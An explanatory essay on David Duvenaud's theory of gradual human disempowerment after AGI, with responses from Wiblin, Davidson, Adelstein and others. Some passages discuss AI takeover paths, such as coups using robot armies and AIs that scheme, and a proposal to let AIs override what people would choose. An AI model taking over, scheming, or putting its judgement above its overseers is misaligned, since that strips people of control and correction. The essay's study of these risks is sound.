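# David Duvenaud on what a good human future after AGI could be

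## Why does Duvenaud expect people to lose influence even if AI does what it is told?

David Duvenaud is a professor of computer science and statistics at the University of Toronto who made his name in machine learning. From June 2023 to October 2024 he led a team at the AI company Anthropic that built safety tests for its models. According to *David Duvenaud*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he now works mainly on "civilizational alignment", or what it would take to keep states and institutions serving human interests once machines can do everything people do. He gave his fullest account of the subject in an interview with Rob Wiblin for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded on 21 August 2025 and released on 27 January 2026. He told Wiblin that he got started by asking people at the AI labs what would happen after they succeeded,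 and how the system they had built would end up running the country. He expected the government to ask for a version that never refuses an order, and the labs to have little choice but to supply it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all the work a human can do, at least as well. Alignment means making an AI pursue the goals of the people it serves. Duvenaud also applies the word to institutions, so an aligned state is one that mostly gives its citizens what they want. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people in them, without any sudden takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which Duvenaud wrote with five others, introduced the term. A peer-reviewed version appeared the same year at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

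Most research on catastrophic risk from AI concerns misuse, or systems that deceive their makers and seize power. Duvenaud supposes that researchers have solved the second problem and every AI obeys its operator. He still expects people to lose influence, because those giving the orders compete with one another. His small-scale example is clickbait. Viewers regret the hours they spend on it and producers know what they are making, but a producer who switches to long educational videos loses the audience. If each of them had an obedient AI, the market would still reward clickbait. In *Will AI make us obsolete?*, an essay for the Guardian Weekly, Duvenaud (2025) stressed that if AI and robotics keep improving, people become obsolete by default, without anyone plotting it.

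### Being needed

Duvenaud links losing jobs to losing political influence through a claim about history. He told 80,000 Hours that citizens have never had much direct control over their governments, even in the West. He said Western states have treated people well for the last two or three hundred years because they needed them, and because freedom, private property and self-determination proved the best way to produce growth.

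Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways people keep large institutions serving their interests. People act deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting. They also influence institutions without having to intend it, because institutions cannot run without human work and judgement. Kulveit and colleagues give more weight to this unintended influence. A government needs people to staff its offices and pay its taxes, as well as soldiers and police, who may balk at some of their orders. This dependence is easy to overlook because no one has ever seen a state without it.

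AGI would end the state's dependence on its citizens. Machines would do the work, the treasury would draw its revenue from AI profits, and automated forces would not refuse orders. Competition would put pressure even on governments that wanted to keep educating and consulting their citizens out of conviction. Doing so costs money and slows decisions, so they would fall behind rivals that put the same resources into machines. Duvenaud adds a pressure from inside the country. People with no jobs and only a state payment to live on would have every reason to become full-time activists for a larger share, and a government that let them would find itself "blown around by who's winning the activism war this week".

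Duvenaud sums up his view as "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He would worry a great deal about a government that didn't depend on people, even if humans ran it, but little about a machine government that still depended on them.

This argument combines two claims, the second much bolder than the first. The first is that rulers who need farmers must keep them alive. That is hard to dispute, but it guarantees farmers very little, since even North Korea meets that standard. The second is that rulers who need farmers must also give them rights, which is true only where free people produce more, or fight better, than coerced ones.

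Duvenaud supports the bolder claim with a story he credits to the political scientist Allan Dafoe. Prussia began to educate its population in the 1700s because musket armies, which needed men with some schooling, were beating the old combination of knights and poorly armed peasants. The elites did not want a more capable populace, but military competition forced them to educate it. If that is how states came to invest in their people, Duvenaud argues, it is some evidence that "the same thing can happen in reverse". The story fits schooling better than liberty, since Prussia remained an absolute monarchy throughout that century. South Korea and Taiwan, which Kulveit and colleagues mention, are better examples because autocratic governments there invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed after two generations.

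Duvenaud's closest present-day analogue to the future he fears is Saudi Arabia, where the government gets most of its wealth from oil and a favoured class holds comfortable make-work jobs. Members of this class have little room for politics, and anyone who makes trouble for Mohammed bin Salman, the crown prince, can expect to lose their job at the very least. Political scientists call a country that lives more on income such as oil revenue than on its citizens' taxes a "rentier state". Duvenaud's example of oil wealth managed well is Norway, where a strong democratic government was able to commit, at least for the short and medium term, to sharing the money.

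The contrast between Norway and Saudi Arabia is hard to explain on a strict reading of his theory. Both states have oil, but only Saudi Arabia has had the purges, so institutions evidently matter on their own, at least when they are strong before the money arrives. Neither country fully tests the theory, though, because Norwegians still work and pay taxes, and the Saudi government still needs human soldiers and police.

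### The economy, the state and culture

In the economy, people's loss of influence starts with wages. Kulveit and colleagues point out that about 60% of American GDP goes to pay for labour and that consumer spending comes to around 70%, so the economy consists largely of people making things for other people. If AI takes over the work, workers lose income and, with it, their influence as customers. Firms keep handing work to AI because rivals that do so outcompete them. A firm can copy an AI worker for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. The shift can even begin before the technology is ready, as people stop investing in skills they expect machines to acquire. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* reports Duvenaud's prediction that companies will freeze hiring because they expect better AI workers the year after. Rising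 pay in the meantime would be weak evidence against this, because in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages grow at first and then collapse before machines have taken over every task.

Economists have a standard reply, the principle of comparative advantage. Even if machines are better at everything, the economy gains when they concentrate on what they do best and leave the rest to people, so some work at some wage always remains. Duvenaud accepts the principle, but he argues in the 80,000 Hours interview that employing somebody carries costs and risks beyond the wage. Nobody wants to hire twelve-year-olds, even at a dollar an hour, and the law forbids it. He thinks adults would come to look much the same beside machines, and putting a human surgeon in charge of an operation would seem as reckless as letting a child perform it.

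Wiblin made what may be the better argument, that machines could eventually do a job for less than it costs to feed a person, and so fast that waiting for a human and correcting the human's errors would be a net loss. Comparative advantage implies that a mutually profitable wage exists as long as hiring costs are low, but that wage may be too low to live on. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a mild outcome, in which people live well on investments or state payments but make fewer and fewer of the decisions, from a harsh one, in which AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials.

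Kulveit and colleagues focus on the security forces when they discuss the state. A government that relies on human troops cannot treat the population they come from too badly, because the troops can refuse orders or stand aside during a revolt. Automated forces remove that check, and AI surveillance might let a government stop protests before they form. Laws that AI systems draft and interpret could also become too complex for citizens to follow without an AI of their own. Duvenaud doubts that any of this requires a dictator. He expects politicians to end up relaying AI advice, and to represent voters better for a while as a result. He compares this to the British monarchy, which kept the throne while the real decisions moved very gradually to Parliament and the free press.

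Culture is the hardest of the three to define, and Duvenaud credits the idea to his co-author Jan Kulveit. The paper treats beliefs, customs and works of art as things that spread by copying, somewhat as genes do. Until now they have needed people to spread them, and a custom that ruined the people who followed it tended to disappear with them. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a Christian sect that rejected both violence and sex. That limit weakens once AIs produce culture and talk to one another, because an idea could then spread among AIs even if it harmed people.

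The evidence for this so far is slight. Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, the text ended up in training data, and later models from other companies slipped into the same character after a few lines of prompting. Duvenaud pointed instead to OpenAI's attempt in August 2025 to retire its model GPT-4o, when users who had formed intense attachments to it protested so loudly that the company gave way. Wiblin could not see how this was disempowerment, and Duvenaud agreed that in itself it was not, because people wanted more of the model and got it. But he took it as an early sign that people will campaign for resources to go to AIs.

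Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between the three domains, which might let governments restrain companies and voters restrain governments, can just as well do damage. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to win favourable policy and attitudes. Companies that profit from automation could do the same, grow richer, and lobby harder.

Attempts to protect people in one domain can also weaken their position in another. Suppose the state taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This would meet people's basic needs, but they would depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Citizens once had economic leverage over the state, but now the state would have it over them. Asking the state to protect people from harmful AI-made culture has a similar drawback, because it gives officials more power over what citizens read and hear. People also cannot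 count on keeping their influence in one domain as they lose it in others, since the incentive to hand things over to AI arises separately in each.

All of this assumes that AI keeps improving while people lose influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, says that these scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress, whether or not they state it. Progress might be interrupted if a country with mass unemployment and bitter politics failed to keep its data centres and chip plants on schedule, although competition would push it to keep going, since whoever faltered would fall behind.

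Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that the most likely future is some gradual loss of influence, perhaps until machines make up much of the military, followed by a faster takeover such as a coup. The gradual loss would make the takeover easier. At present, a man who announces on the radio that he is the new president still has to win over many soldiers, and anyone in doubt can call a soldier and ask. With a robot army, a few people with administrator access might be enough. Duvenaud therefore still worries about sudden loss of control, and said research on it is "still massively underinvested in". He thinks the question of how to align a civilisation gets even less investment relative to its importance, though he adds that progress on it is much harder.

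### Would rights outlast the need for workers?

The argument is weakest at the step from redundancy to the loss of rights, which Wiblin challenged. Even if AI very quickly replaced everyone at work in Britain, he said, the country would not obviously start to become autocratic. He argued that its culture and its people's preferences would hinder anyone who tried to cancel elections, and that the population would still have substantial wealth and an interest in defending itself.

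Duvenaud agreed that nothing would happen at once, but he expects support for democracy to wane and the means of resistance to weaken. He gave examples from Canada. He believes that public health officials would have preferred longer lockdowns during COVID, and that the government cut them short because it needed people out running the economy. In the summer of 2025, New Brunswick banned private walks in the woods for fear of forest fires, while industrial activity there continued. The truckers who objected to a vaccine requirement at the US border could drive to the capital and honk for a few weeks because they had big trucks, and no one will have those in an automated economy.

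Only the New Brunswick example isolates the mechanism Duvenaud has in mind, because the government there distinguished between what the economy needed and what people merely enjoyed. Opponents of lockdown also had votes, so their example cannot separate the effect of economic need from that of fear of the next election. The truckers had heavy vehicles and an indispensable trade, but many protest movements have had neither.

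Wiblin also noticed a tension in this account, since people lose political power but have more capacity than ever to make trouble, with so much free time and AI to help them. Duvenaud agreed, and said the trouble would provoke the crackdown. A state can tolerate roadblocks when most people have jobs to go to. If 30% or 40% of people had nothing else to do, he thinks, no government could survive protest as effective as today's, and whichever party held office would have to restrict it. But governments facing crowds they could not disperse have often made concessions instead. Duvenaud's outcome therefore seems to require the automated police to arrive before the crowds do, or soon after.

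That leaves competition between states, which Wiblin doubted would be fierce enough to constrain a prime minister. Duvenaud allowed that coordination could be the "saving throw", if leaders saw the race to the bottom coming and agreed early enough to stay out of it. He is not confident that they would, because people can see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as they may have done before the First World War. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2024 article by MacInnes and others, who argue that competition between states strongly influences how far they support human flourishing, and that under such conditions "what is effective becomes mandatory". An applicant to a 2025 workshop that Duvenaud helped to organise answered them with a game-theoretic model. In the model, two rival powers, with no third involved, reach a stable arrangement in which both still spend heavily on their citizens'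 welfare.

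## What would he count as a good future?

Duvenaud has no blueprint for life after AGI. In 2025 he helped organise a workshop on whether any stable post-AGI society would be a good one, and he reported "no slam dunks". He judges futures by who decides, and told 80,000 Hours that he would accept one in which something like the people alive now roughly decide what happens to everything else. They might keep Earth as a nature reserve, living on it somewhat as the Amish live in America, and leave the rest of the universe to stranger beings. They might decide to build successors they admire more than themselves. Duvenaud sees no need to rank such outcomes in advance, since people who kept their influence could do that later. He would be very surprised if the best possible world for those successors required everyone now alive to die first.

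People can pass this test without making many decisions themselves. Duvenaud expects that in a good outcome they will eventually have handed most decisions to AI. His condition is that people who thought it over would give the AIs "two thumbs up" if the AIs asked how they had been running things.

The weak point is the step where people think it over, because if AIs also produce most of the culture people live in, they may shape the judgement they ask for. Duvenaud is aware of this difficulty, and told Wiblin that a statistic such as the human share of GDP could not settle whether people had "been hacked", as judged by present standards, or had built better beings and were right to support them. His own test has the same problem until someone specifies whose standards count, and from what time.

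People also disagree about what they want, and Wiblin thought more capable technology would make this worse. Buddhists, Muslims, Christians and secular people can mostly agree today that better health and education would be a good next step, but they might want radically different things once somebody could build each group's ideal world. Duvenaud called this a huge problem, but one that anyone with a proposal for the future has to face. He said disagreement limits how well things can go, but is no reason to let competition decide the outcome instead of finding some human compromise. He had been gloomier in *Interview with David Duvenaud* (2022), one of Vael Gates's interviews with AI researchers about risk. There he said that whatever the future, some fraction of 7 billion people would hate it, and that even one person's principles conflict so much that "we're probably going to be horrified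 by the future".

His reply to Wiblin is fair, but he hasn't worked out how many people must approve of a future for it to count as good, or how much a minority may lose. He said it would be better for "at least some people" to get what they want than for competition to settle the matter. Taken literally, that favours a tyrant with ordinary human tastes over unchecked competition. Duvenaud clearly doesn't welcome tyrants, and he counts a permanent world government with the wrong values as a form of doom.

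### Choosing what to be selected for

Duvenaud's shortest description of a good outcome is that people control their own fitness function, a term from biology and computer science for the measure that determines which variants survive and multiply. Some such measure will apply whatever people do. He argues that if nobody chooses it, it will be growth, because whatever expands fastest ends up with most of the resources, and that people who have to optimise for growth will lose much of what they value.

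Duvenaud says even a generous welfare state would be unstable in the long run if it paid every person an income and put no limit on births. The groups with the largest families would collect a growing share of the money, and the others would have to copy them or dwindle. The state would have to choose some rule, and the best he hopes for is one that people have thought hard about before they are stuck with it. As Wiblin pointed out, the rule would probably have to restrict reproduction, so even in the good outcome people would lose a freedom that most now take for granted.

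People stand to lose their non-competitive values, the things they care about that give no advantage in competition and so vanish unless someone protects them. Sight, memory and communication are safe because any successor would need them. Duvenaud's examples of things at risk are children's laughter, the family farm and the particular languages people speak. Languages show the distinction most clearly, since communication will survive but French may not. They can also disappear without anyone wanting them to. Parents already give up small languages for larger ones that will get their children jobs.

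Duvenaud often meets people who say they would not mind if robots or aliens ran the Earth in a thousand years. His own first reaction is much the same, which he puts down to lack of practice. People form preferences about things they can act on, and hardly anyone acts on the year 3000. A dog has no opinion about which house it should live in next year, but someone could work out a preference for it by chaining together its many short-term wants. Duvenaud works out his own long-term preference this way, starting with his children. They will have children of their own, and so on, so if another race has taken over by the end of the thousand years, he asks on which day somebody killed, starved or replaced his descendants, or uploaded them (copied their minds onto a computer).

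The exercise works well against a violent ending but less well against a slow one. If each generation has fewer children than the last, nobody may be able to name the day. Duvenaud told Gates about another slow path, in which a person living on a computer would easily accept a few more improvements that their old self would have thought a little weird, perhaps merging with a thousand other brains.

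### Locking values in

Duvenaud favours value lock-in, which means fixing a set of values so that they govern the long-term future. Many people who think about that future consider lock-in a danger. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that people want it almost by definition, because if someone is content for a value to change, it is unclear in what sense they hold it. He would fix values at an abstract level and leave out details that merely suit present circumstances. If someone replies that they want moral progress, he says that progress is then the value they want to lock in.

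Duvenaud thinks the usual historical argument against locking in today's values rests on what he calls a moral optical illusion. The argument is that people a thousand years ago held moral views that now look monstrous, so it would have been a disaster if they had made them permanent, and it would be a disaster for people today to do the same. But the past looks worse the further back one goes because people judge it by how far its values are from their own. If they judged the future the same way, it would look worse the further forward they went. People alive in the year 3000 will be glad that earlier people failed to lock in their values, but they would be glad whatever they had come to believe, so their approval is no evidence of progress.

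He already held part of this view in 2022, when he told Gates that the way people live now would shock their ancestors of a century ago, and that he couldn't say the ancestors were wrong. But he felt differently about the future then. He called himself a transhumanist, someone who hopes technology will take people beyond their present bodies and minds. He said he would love to be part of "some planet sized computer brain", and doubted that human values meant much on that scale. A society that deliberately limited its own growth sounded horrible to him, but by 2025 his best hope was a society that had managed to choose something other than growth.

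The optical-illusion argument depends on moral anti-realism, the view that nothing is good or bad independently of what minds value. Duvenaud holds this view but says he takes morality very seriously. Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, and that people can discover them. Wiblin said that if people had locked in the natural science of the year 1000, they would have kept making errors forever, and that the same would be true of their morals if ethics is like science.

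In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), the philosopher Michael Huemer pointed to a pervasive trend towards liberal values over human history. He argued that this supports moral realism because the best explanation is that liberalism is objectively correct. Anti-realists who see only drift have to explain why values kept moving in one direction. Other philosophers think natural causes can explain this, and Duvenaud's account of the past supplies one. If states granted freedom because free people produced more, values would have become more liberal whether or not liberalism was true, and the trend could reverse once states stopped needing workers. AGI would test the two explanations, but by then it might be late to act on the result.

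Duvenaud replied to the moral realist that even if there are moral facts, the successors that competition produces would by default care about growth rather than those facts. If people today happen to care about the true morality, they need to preserve it. This is a good answer to anyone who would leave the future to chance, but it doesn't help if people today are wrong about important moral facts, because lock-in would then preserve their mistakes.

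One can also reject lock-in without being a moral realist. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, a forum comment, uses ancient Rome as an example. People today are glad to live by their own standards rather than Roman ones, and they don't need a theory of objective goodness to feel that way. They can wish the same for later civilisations. Duvenaud could answer that this wish is a preference about how values should change, and so one more thing to lock in. But if "lock-in" includes a commitment to open-ended change, there is little left to dispute except which changes to allow.

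His two-thumbs-up condition suggests allowing the changes in values that people would endorse after thinking about them, and preventing those that prevail only through competition. This standard allows for a kind of moral progress even without moral facts. A slaveholder who frees his slaves because an argument persuaded him has changed his values in a way he endorses, unlike a society whose values shift because one group outbreeds another.

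### AIs with interests of their own

Suppose future AIs have preferences, or can fare well or badly, and most humans ignore this and use them as tools. Wiblin pointed out that locking in human control would then mean an endless atrocity, and that somebody who cared about wellbeing might prefer the AIs to take over. Duvenaud thought it would be a happy coincidence if giving up control turned out to be the best thing to do. Civilisations that developed without anyone directing them have produced slavery and oppressive governments, and an AI civilisation might keep its own underclass of mistreated AIs. Siding with the AIs against humans one disagrees with wouldn't help either, because the AIs' morality would keep evolving under competition. This is a strong reason to doubt that a takeover would help the AIs who needed help, but it gives no reason to think that human control would help them.

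Duvenaud takes the danger of machine suffering seriously, because he thinks people have strong incentives not to ask about it as long as the machines do useful work. But he expects political pressure for AI rights to prevail: "They're going to end up having rights." He thinks AIs will be making the best culture, people will want to be on the right side of history, and those with little to lose will see championing AIs as their best option. He grants that the champions may be right. In December 2025, he again discussed why aligning AI to humanity may become unpopular, in the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*.

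Duvenaud gives the example of a family living happily on an acre of land. The rest of society comes to see them as "criminally decadent", because the resources that keep a few human brains working could run millions of virtual beings who are more sympathetic and, on whatever scale people then use, morally superior. An anti-realist can't defend the family by appealing to a moral fact. Duvenaud's defence of people in that position is simply "These are my values; this is what I care about."

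### The case for handing over

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs about ethics as Bentham's Bulldog, argued in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, provided they keep revising their values in response to moral argument. In a footnote, he says Duvenaud seems to favour locking in current values. Adelstein compares this to the ancient Egyptians imposing their values on every later society.

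Adelstein thinks AIs could be more virtuous than people, as well as cleverer and faster. He compares leaving humans a veto to letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. Before ending the veto, he would wait for strong evidence that the AIs were not scheming, were good at philosophy, held stable preferences, and had done well with smaller decisions, such as running a company.

He compares three worlds. In the first, someone optimises the world for the right values. In the second, someone optimises it for a compromise among reasonable moral views. In the third, nobody optimises it for any particular values, which is what he expects if humans stay in charge. He guesses that the second world has less than a tenth of the value of the first, and the third less than a tenth of the value of the second. If so, keeping humans in charge would lose more than 99% of the possible value.

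The ratios are so steep because moral theories differ enormously on the best use of a universe. Under one theory of population ethics, a world's value is the sum of everyone's welfare, so the ideal world might contain a vast number of barely happy lives. Under another, an extra life is good only if its welfare exceeds some threshold, so the same world could be worse than an empty one.

Adelstein and Duvenaud agree more than the footnote suggests. Both expect that if nobody steers values, they will drift towards whatever spreads best, and both want to prevent this. Adelstein would have the AIs work out whether there are any moral facts. If there are none, the AIs would pursue a compromise weighted by the views people would reach after ideal reflection, which is fairly close to Duvenaud's thumbs-up. Adelstein would also consider a deal in which humans keep the solar system and AIs decide what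 happens to the rest.

Adelstein and Duvenaud disagree about what AIs should do when they reach a conclusion that people reject. Adelstein expects this to happen on the most important questions. He thinks most people wouldn't care much if a superintelligence told them that the suffering of wild animals was a big deal, and he counts this as a reason not to let them decide. Duvenaud would presumably see it as a failed test. On the podcast of Forethought, the research organisation where he wrote the essay, Adelstein leaned towards telling AIs to do what is objectively good rather than what humans would want on reflection, though he expects the two to converge.

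Ten months before the essay came out, Duvenaud gave a reply of sorts in his interview. He agreed that the results would be very good if everybody got much more capable AI on the same day, asked it what to do for the good of humanity and then did it. But he expects AI to spread gradually, roughly according to who already has power, and competition to keep people using it for their own ends. Adelstein's remedies include an international project to build virtuous AIs and regulations that require AIs to be virtuous. Both need the kind of coordination that Duvenaud fears will come too late.

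Somebody would also have to judge when an AI was good enough at philosophy. Adelstein suggests getting some assurance that it is, then asking it whether its values are objectively right. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed him for Forethought, doubted that AIs could evaluate themselves as well as this plan requires.

### The probability of doom

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he put the probability of doom by 2100 at 70 to 80%. The title of an April 2025 Doom Debates interview, *Top AI Professor Has 85% P(Doom)*, gives a slightly higher figure, and he does not appear to have published a new estimate in 2026. By doom he means a world in which he can see that almost everything he values is gone, even if people survive in some form. They might, for example, exist as poor digital copies that nobody ever runs. He would almost call it doom even if amazing beings replaced humanity, because he thinks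 the death of his family and most other people would be so bad. He calls this attitude "very parochial".

Wiblin asked how far Duvenaud's probability of doom would fall if he thought a dynamic world full of intelligent beings was good, even if he found nothing beautiful in what they did. Duvenaud said it would fall to 5 to 10%, which is his probability that a stable world government takes hold and gets values mostly wrong. By his numbers, 86 to 94% of the doom he expects consists of futures in which competition wins, and a person who valued those futures would not call them doom.

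However, Duvenaud gave the lower figure only for someone who thinks that competition flourishing is valuable in itself, which is a rather unusual view. Someone who cares about happy minds of any kind would also need the winners to be happy, and Duvenaud sees only a small chance of "amazing beings having awesome lives". He thinks competition is more likely to produce something like locusts, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's image for beings that want only to expand. He gave no figure for people who care about happy minds, but it would presumably be much closer to 70% than to 5%.

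The estimate also depends on his forecast that competition will beat coordination at the highest level. He points out that empires have always failed when they tried to lock in their values. Wiblin expects the reverse: either one group will win outright, or several will agree to divide up space. Duvenaud said his intuitions here were very weak and that no one should take his answer very seriously. He later agreed that he was also pessimistic because he expected excessive government control of AI. That sounds more like the outcome he had rated at 5 to 10%, unless governments tighten their control because they are competing with one another.

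He is no surer about the values. He described himself as "pretty morally confused", and said that if he meditated on it more he might be content with von Neumann probes (spacecraft that build copies of themselves) high-fiving each other as they take over the universe. He sets such worlds aside because if whatever happens will be fine, it doesn't matter what anyone does now, and he would rather worry about the worlds where it does. This is sensible if the future will either be fine anyway or need protecting from competition, but it leaves out the future that worries Wiblin and Adelstein, in which humans keep control and do the harm themselves.

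## Which hopeful pictures does he doubt, and how do others answer him?

After the July 2025 workshop on life after AGI, Duvenaud wrote that no one had yet proposed an especially plausible way for the world to keep respecting human interests. In *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* (2025), he added that doom was not obvious, but that the best plan still seemed to be basically "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold".

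Most hopeful pictures depend on one half of that plan or the other. In some, people live on their investments, draw an income from the state or keep a piece of the Earth for themselves, but they need others to honour a claim that they can no longer back up with their work. Other pictures rely on AI advisers good enough to warn people in time.

### Living on capital

If people own the AIs, they receive the profits. Wages may disappear, but the owners would be richer than ever, and it isn't obvious how they would lose that wealth.

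Duvenaud answers with the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. They owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. As far as he understands, they ended up a little poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer. The example shows how an owning class can miss out on new wealth even if no one takes its property. It is less alarming as a forecast, because most aristocrats went on living comfortably for generations. Some also took part in industry, like the Duke of Bridgewater, who built a canal to carry coal from his own mines.

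His modern example is the market for AI shares. In August 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that an ordinary person who expected AI to be the next big thing had no direct way to invest in Anthropic or xAI, because both were private companies. Nobody planned this exclusion, which he blamed mostly on consumer-protection laws and rules that discourage companies from going public. Ordinary people can buy shares once a company lists them, but by then they have missed the early growth.

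People who live on capital are also more exposed to a single disaster than workers, who can earn more if they lose their savings. A pensioner who loses their pension may starve. Once nobody can sell their labour, everyone is in the pensioner's position, and a theft, a bad law or a foolish investment could ruin them for good.

Tom Davidson made the best case for living on capital in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), his rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He argued that owners don't have to understand the machine economy because their AIs can invest for them, much as venture capitalists invest other people's money today. That should work unless the AIs are badly misaligned. He also doubted that AIs that earned wages would get rich. AIs are easy to copy, so competition could push their pay down to the cost of the computing power they run on, leaving them nothing to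 save. If they did earn more, the state could tax it at over 50%.

In the comments, Duvenaud replied that the same reasoning would prove that companies can never grow, because competition would push their expenses up to their revenue. In practice, some companies earn more than they spend, reinvest the difference, and gain a lasting advantage from their size. Davidson conceded that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to the limit, though he thought they might come close.

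Another participant objected that laws against investing would hold back AIs at least as much as people. Duvenaud answered that the few AIs with access to investing, perhaps because a successful company runs them, could copy themselves quickly and build on their position. The objector still didn't see why those AIs would outgrow humans who had the same access and AI help of their own. The objector has the stronger argument, because restricted access explains why most people would fall behind but not why all of them would.

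This is close to Davidson's own conclusion that the process would concentrate power among a few people. He guessed that humans all losing power to aligned AIs is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. That doesn't help anyone who owns nothing when wages stop. In Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, the economist Phil Trammell argues that wealth is already concentrating as returns move into private markets, and that inheritance will matter far more after automation.

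Even the few might find that their ownership had become a formality. In his reply to Davidson, Kulveit gave the example of the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. It descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the 13th century, and the king once had a large say in what they took and how he spent it. The money still comes in under his name, but he no longer controls it. A participant answered that British kings did not lose their power gradually and subtly. Charles I was executed, Parliament's side overthrew James II, and later monarchs gave up power knowing what had happened to those two. On this reading, the history of the monarchy supports the older fear of a violent takeover better than it supports Duvenaud's fear of a gradual loss of power.

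Duvenaud concedes that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans wouldn't go on collecting some small rent forever, and he finds it plausible that they would. But he argues that they would be very vulnerable, legally owning an economy perhaps thousands of times larger than today's that they neither run nor understand.

### A universal basic income

Davidson suggested that, to help people without capital, the state could tax AI, give everyone a sum of money, and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. After that, nobody would depend on a yearly decision to redistribute. The more familiar proposal is a universal basic income (UBI), a regular state payment to everyone, whether or not they work.

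Duvenaud expects such a world to be pleasant at first. Almost everything would be cheaper and better, and people might enjoy their luxury apartments for a long time. But he worries about what UBI would do to their relations with one another. He calls UBI zero-sum, even if the economy is growing exponentially, and an invented example shows what he means.

Suppose ten people live on a fund that pays out 100 units a year, so each gets 10. The machines double the fund's income, and each person now gets 20, but nothing any of them did affected the total. If one of them persuades the state that she deserves a double share, the fund is split into eleven shares, and she gets about 36 while the others get about 18 each. They are still better off than the year before, but all of her extra income came from them. She can only get ahead of the others at their expense, whereas in an economy where people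 work, she could get rich by opening a bakery and everyone else would get bread.

The rules about who receives a share matter even more. If one of the ten has ten children and each child qualifies, twenty people divide the 200 units. The other nine get 10 each, the same as before the fund grew, while the new family collects 110. Duvenaud expects similar fights over who counts as human, because hybrids of humans and AIs would have strong reason to claim the payment. Wiblin imagined people collecting it for foetuses, or copying their minds onto computers and claiming for every copy. Davidson thought the problem was manageable. He wrote that supporting everyone now alive would be very cheap, even if each person could have up to eight children, though stricter limits would have to follow.

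Duvenaud fears most for liberalism, by which he means letting other people choose their own religion, get rich and live as they like. He calls himself "a huge liberalism enjoyer". In his account, Europeans adopted political tolerance after religious wars showed how destructive intolerance was. Economic freedom won, he says, because it made nearly everyone richer, though people find this hard to believe. Both become harder to sustain when the state pays for every way of life, because the state has to decide what to fund and each group gains by arguing that its neighbours deserve less.

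He thinks tolerance has also relied on differences between people being small. People don't mind if the Amish next door have larger families, because it makes little difference within fifty years, and they never had to fear that John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people of the last century, would take over the Earth. After AGI, differences in how fast groups grow and how clever their members are could become enormous.

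Duvenaud himself pointed out that people could work together to persuade the government, or the AIs, to give humans a larger total, and then one person's success would help the rest. He admitted that his argument might therefore not be decisive. He also said it would be a huge tragedy if his interview led people to think they were already in a zero-sum game, and that they should protect liberalism until things change a lot.

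Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein of the University of Hong Kong think that liberalism can survive AGI. In *Liberalism Forever* they argue that market economies under democratic government are the best way to navigate the far future. They say that writers who fear gradual disempowerment underestimate the institutions that have helped liberal societies outlast similar predictions of crisis. They told Forethought that inequality is a comparatively boring problem because governments already know how to solve it, by taxing the rich and transferring the money.

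Tax and transfer would feed people, but Duvenaud thinks it would also set them against each other, so the disagreement is about whether voters would keep supporting it once nearly everyone lived on it. One standard argument for democracy is that rulers who need many supporters have to govern for many people. Salib and Goldstein grant much of Duvenaud's case here, accepting that loyal AI officials and soldiers could let an autocrat do without those supporters, which might make autocracy more competitive than it is now.

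They would also give votes to AIs with their own values, rather than hand all decisions to a superintelligence. This would keep politics plural, but it brings back the problem of the ten children. An AI that can copy itself can multiply its votes, so somebody would have to decide which copies count, and humans could soon be a minority of the electorate under any rule.

How generous states can be also depends on their rivals. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* summarises talks from the July workshop by speakers on both sides of the dispute over whether competition between states erodes welfare. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, presented the case that it can, based on work with Allan Dafoe. In Duvenaud's rough summary, an arms race takes money from the poor.

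Liam Patell of GovAI, an AI governance research group, answered with the two-power model. It uses evolutionary game theory, the study of which strategies survive when successful ones spread and unsuccessful ones die out. The generous outcome in the model is an equilibrium, meaning that it persists because no one who could change it gains by doing so.

The model shows that competition between states need not destroy welfare, but it is weaker as a forecast. States that could stay in a good equilibrium would still have to reach it, and Patell's result covers only two states. The United States and China may be far enough ahead in AI to make that a fair approximation, but the result would not cover a world with a third serious rival.

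### Loyal advisers

Wiblin asked why aligned AIs wouldn't just warn people, for example by telling a voter which policies would protect her rights in the long run, or telling a viewer that a new craze was bad for him. Duvenaud called this "the biggest reason for hope" and said everyone who worries about the problem expects any good outcome to come about largely this way.

His first doubt is that foresight may not be enough, as with the First World War. His everyday example is companies that grow more bureaucratic as they age, even though everyone inside can see it happening and it has happened many times before. An adviser can tell each employee that the company is going wrong, but an employee who stops filling in forms still gets into trouble.

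He also doubts that states and companies will let people have advisers that are fully on their side. Nearly everyone agrees that an AI should refuse to help build a bomb, but it is less clear what it should do for someone who wants to organise a very effective protest, or who has good reasons to want the government gone. No government would be secure if it let AIs use their full abilities against it. He therefore expects officials to have AIs that do whatever they say, and everyone else to have "hobbled civilian versions" that don't give their best advice on opposing the government, where people would need it most.

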